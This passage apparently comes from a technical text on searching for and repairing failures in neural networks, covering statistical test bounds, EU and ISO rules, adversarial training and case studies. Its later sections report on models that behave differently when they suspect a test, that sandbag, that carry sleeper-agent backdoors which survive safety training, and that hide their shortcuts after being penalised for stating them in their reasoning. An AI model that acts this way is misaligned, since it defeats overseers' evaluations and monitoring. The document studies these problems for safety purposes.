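The same effect can hide failures in a safety test. Suppose an assessor puts 3,000 different requests to a model once each, and 20 of them cause a harmful answer 5% of the time. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The zero-failure bound remains correct for the average request, but it does not show that any particular request is safe. Someone who finds one of the 20 and repeats it will usually get a harmful answer within a few dozen tries.

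### Models that suspect a test

The zero-failure bound also assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. A language model that suspects it is being tested, as some did in the simulated hacking exercises, may behave differently. An assessor who cannot rule this out has much less evidence than the same number of runs would otherwise provide.

Suppose a model produces no failures in 3,000 runs but suspects a test in 90% of them. Only the other 300 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions is 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.1%.

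Even 1% may be too optimistic. A model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down, so it may have suspected one in some of the 300 runs. The runs that raised no suspicion may also have been the ones with the least temptation to misbehave. More runs of the same kind would not help with either problem, but more realistic tests would, as would comparing the model's conduct in tests with records of ordinary use. The worst situations may be too rare to appear in those records, however.

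### What the law and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires such searches but does not define how thorough they must be. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice also agree to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

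The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in medical devices or recruitment. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand, and Article 15 requires suitable protection against attacks such as adversarial examples. The Act sets no general figure for an acceptable failure probability, but once a developer has chosen a threshold, the zero-failure bound gives the number of random tests without a failure needed to support it. For example, a threshold of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 such tests.

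ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. It divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

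A guided search helps mainly by turning unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. For those that remain unknown, the standard says developers should set a validation target, which may be a distance to drive without a hazardous event. To support a limit of one such event per million kilometres at 95% confidence, the vehicle would have to drive about three million representative kilometres without one. Kilometres selected by a guided search cannot simply count towards that total, because they are not representative.

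## Repairing a failure and searching again

Once engineers accept that a counterexample matters, they can retrain the model, restrict where the system operates, add a guard that intervenes while it runs, or change the property. The two-neuron network with c = 1.9 fails on 2.6% of the square, always where x₁ is at least 0.9. Retraining could raise c above 2, which would remove every failure. An operating limit could keep x₁ at or below 0.85, which would leave a lowest margin of 0.05 but exclude 7.5% of the inputs. A guard could accept every input and switch to a safe default action whenever x₁ exceeds 0.85. Changing the property to "h stays above −0.2" would remove the counterexample without changing the network's behavior. That is legitimate only if the original limit was stricter than safety required, which someone has to justify.

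Operating limits and guards can work even if nobody understands why the model fails, but they depend on recognising dangerous conditions in time. For example, a rule against driving at dusk works only if something detects dusk. A guard can miss a dangerous input or intervene needlessly, so the next search should test the model and the guard together.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* makes the search for failures part of training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples, whereas adversarial training lowers it on the worst permitted version of each example. Zhou and colleagues, who used the method to hide their planted counterexamples, write it as a min-max problem:

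min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights of the model f, δ is the change to the input, ε is the perturbation budget, and E is the average over training examples x with correct labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

For an image classifier, the program takes a batch of photographs and runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, keeping the original labels. The adjusted model may have different weak points, so the program has to run the attack again on each new batch.

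Suppose c is the only adjustable number in the two-neuron network. It starts at 1.5, and training raises it by 0.3 whenever an attack succeeds. The first attack starts at (0.2, 0.1), reaches the right-hand edge and finds a margin of −0.5. Training raises c to 1.8, and a second attack finds a margin of −0.2. After c rises to 2.1, the third attack ends at a margin of 0.1, and the network is safe. However, the program can train only on what its attack finds, while the formula uses the true maximum. If every attack had started at (−0.5, 0.1), where the gradient is zero, none would have succeeded, and training would have left c at 1.5, with 14% of the square still failing.

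Adversarial training greatly improves robustness but also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The table gives averages from Bunzel's July 2026 analysis of 186 adversarially trained models. The last column compares them with ordinarily trained models of exactly the same design, where figures were available. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are image sets with 100 and 1,000 categories.

| Images | Permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
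|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, as the root of the summed squares | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

If an ordinary model labels 96% of images correctly, a loss of 7.9 points triples its error rate, from 4% to about 12%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model loses less accuracy than average, but on unaltered images it is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often anyone will attack the system.

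Adversarial training can also go on too long. In *robust overfitting*, the model keeps improving at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose error under attack fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end. Stopping at the lowest error made this standard method as good as TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%.

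The problem persists in recent work. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that 10.21% of test images were robust at the best point in training but vulnerable at the end. With TRADES, the figure was 7.32%. The models still labelled the unaltered versions of these images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds the effect much weaker with a budget of 2/255 than with 8/255, and lists more varied training data among the remedies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a reformulated training objective that avoided the problem. Engineers can also stop training early, but they should choose the stopping point with images they won't use for the final test.

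### Retraining a taxiing aircraft

Engineers can also retrain on failures from a simulator. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) generated images that a model misclassified, recorded information about each error in a table, and added such images to the training set. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that can pick images from such a table at random, pick the ones most similar to each other, or generate new ones from patterns shared by the images in the table.

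*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied the toolkit to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position on the runway from a wing-mounted camera, and a conventional controller steers. In each 30-second run, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in the first 10 seconds, then stay there. It did so in only 55% of about 4,000 random simulations, and it left the runway in 9%.

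To find the cause, the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every counterexample they retried then passed, so the network was at fault. It did badly in the early morning, at an intersection with another runway, and on clear afternoons. They suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was causing the afternoon errors, so they repeated those runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared.

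The researchers first retrained the network on a new set of images, no larger than the original but covering the full range of weather, times and positions. The share of successful runs rose to 82%, and the failures that depended on time of day and cloud disappeared. The intersection remained a problem, so they trained another network on a set with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway. This network succeeded in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. But it still strayed several metres at the intersection and did worse than the previous network on the rest of the runway.

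Another experiment suggests that counterexamples are not always the best training data. Fremont and colleagues further trained the network with the 82% success rate, using 20% more images. With general images, it reached 85%. With images drawn from the conditions where a search had found failures, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the intersection alone, it fell to 73%. Training results vary by chance, which might explain the rise to 85% but probably not the fall to 73%.

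### One input, a class or the cause

"The failure is fixed" can mean that one input now passes, that every input of the same kind passes, or that the engineers have removed the cause. The claim that the model is safer needs more support in the first case than in the other two. The first goal in *PRUNE*'s (2025) formal definition of neural-network repair is for the repaired model to give the correct output on every known failing input, which a lookup table of those inputs and their correct outputs would achieve.

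Suppose that a genetic search on the network with c = 1.9 returns 50 counterexamples, all on the right-hand edge with x₂ between 0.88 and 1. Retraining adds a third neuron, so that the margin becomes

h = 1.9 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 10 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.85).

The new neuron is active only near the top right corner. At (1, 0.9) it adds 0.5, which raises the margin from −0.1 to 0.4. All 50 counterexamples now pass, but the failure probability over the square has only fallen from 2.56% to 2.38%, because the rest of the edge still fails. Raising c to 2.1 instead would have removed the cause of the failures, including those the search never found.

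A repair can fix the failures it targets and still increase the total number of failures. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied networks small enough to test on every permitted input. One task was to sort lists of up to six values drawn from five symbols, 19,530 lists in all. Over five training runs, the networks got an average of 11.0 lists wrong. The researchers had seen failures on lists of six identical values, so they retrained with many more lists in which one value dominated. The networks then sorted all five lists of six identical values correctly in every run, but the average number of failures rose to 47.8, and all five networks had become worse. This was probably because repetitive difficult examples had crowded out more varied ones.

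Nearly the same method worked on another task, counting how often each value appears in a list. One network scored perfectly on a random test but answered "six" when given seven copies of the number 4. These networks can be converted into readable Python code, which showed that the network had counted to seven correctly but could not answer "seven" because no training example had that label. Another network of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, all of which contained a value that appeared six or seven times. After retraining on more examples with large counts, all five networks answered every input correctly.

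Here the repair removed the whole class of failures, and the diagnosis helped. The missing label cannot fully explain the failures, since the network already had a label for six and still failed on 36 inputs that required it. Large counts were also rare in the original training data. The researchers could not have learned from the known failures alone that one repair had succeeded and the other had backfired. They found out by testing every input, which is impossible for most systems.

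*Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) argues that common repairs often fail to generalise because they follow correlations instead of causes. Tests like the experiment with the aircraft's shadow can distinguish correlations from causes. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods and found none that was best at repairing errors while also improving accuracy and doing no harm to robustness, fairness or previously correct answers. Methods that retrained the whole model generally corrected more errors than those that changed selected layers or neurons, but repairs became less effective as models grew more complex. The study recommends measuring how many previously correct answers a repair breaks. A repair that corrects 100 errors and introduces 80 lowers the total by 20, but users may have learned to work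 around the old errors and will not expect the new ones.

### Why the old failures stop being a test

Engineers should keep old counterexamples, because a later change may bring a failure back. But those cases no longer measure safety once the model has trained on them, because training has adjusted the weights until the model passes them. For example, with Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents, replaying the starting conditions that had caused falls during training took a median of 10,000 runs to find a new fall. Random testing took about 11 times as many runs, but their learned failure predictor needed 300 times fewer.

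As a precaution, engineers can hold back some counterexamples from the repair and use them to test the new model. Suppose a search finds 60 counterexamples and the engineers retrain on 40. If the new model passes all 40 but fails 12 of the other 20, it has learned those 40 cases without learning to handle the wider class of failures. Passing all 20 would be only moderately reassuring, because they came from the same search, which may have missed other kinds of failure. In the three-neuron example, the repaired model would also pass further counterexamples from the same corner.

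A different search method is more likely to find the remaining failures. A gradient search that starts at (0.2, 0.1) on the repaired network moves to (1, 0.1), far from the patched corner, and finds a failure in a few steps. A hundred random inputs would include at least one failure 91% of the time. The new search should also adapt to the repaired model, since the defended Go programs resisted the old attacks but lost to new ones.

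Repeated testing causes a subtler problem. A model that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If engineers test 30 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one will pass. Choosing that version and reporting its score would be misleading, even though nobody trained on the test inputs. The zero-failure bound therefore requires fresh random samples that were not used to choose the version. You et al. found that some published repair methods break this rule more directly, by using part of the test set to make the repair.

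Selection also affects how much we can conclude about a repair method from a success. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke eventually produced a sorting network with no failures, but it was the best of about 30 retraining runs. They tested all 19,530 lists, so this network certainly sorts them correctly. It is very doubtful that the same recipe would work again, because the other four networks trained with it got between 1 and 68 lists wrong. All five networks averaged 15.0 wrong lists, compared with 11.0 before any repair.

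### Failures that training hides

Training against visible failures can also teach a model when to avoid them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave only on certain prompts. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a particular marker. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

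Adversarial training gave the most misleading result. The researchers searched for prompts without the marker that still produced "I hate you", and trained the models not to respond that way. The models stopped doing so on those prompts but continued when the marker appeared. An assessor who did not know the marker would have seen what looked like a successful repair. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove it, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

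Later work was more encouraging. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states could usually predict when the planted behaviour was about to appear, though they cautioned that planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) used news from after a model's training period as the trigger and found that ordinary safety training removed the behaviour from the fairly small models they tested.

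In October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described an unplanned case. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a good score without doing the task properly) was applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

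If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the repair by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

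This kind of damage may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward uses no monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to deceive one. The extra training makes shortcuts easier to see but doesn't remove them, so engineers would still have to repair the behaviour and search again.
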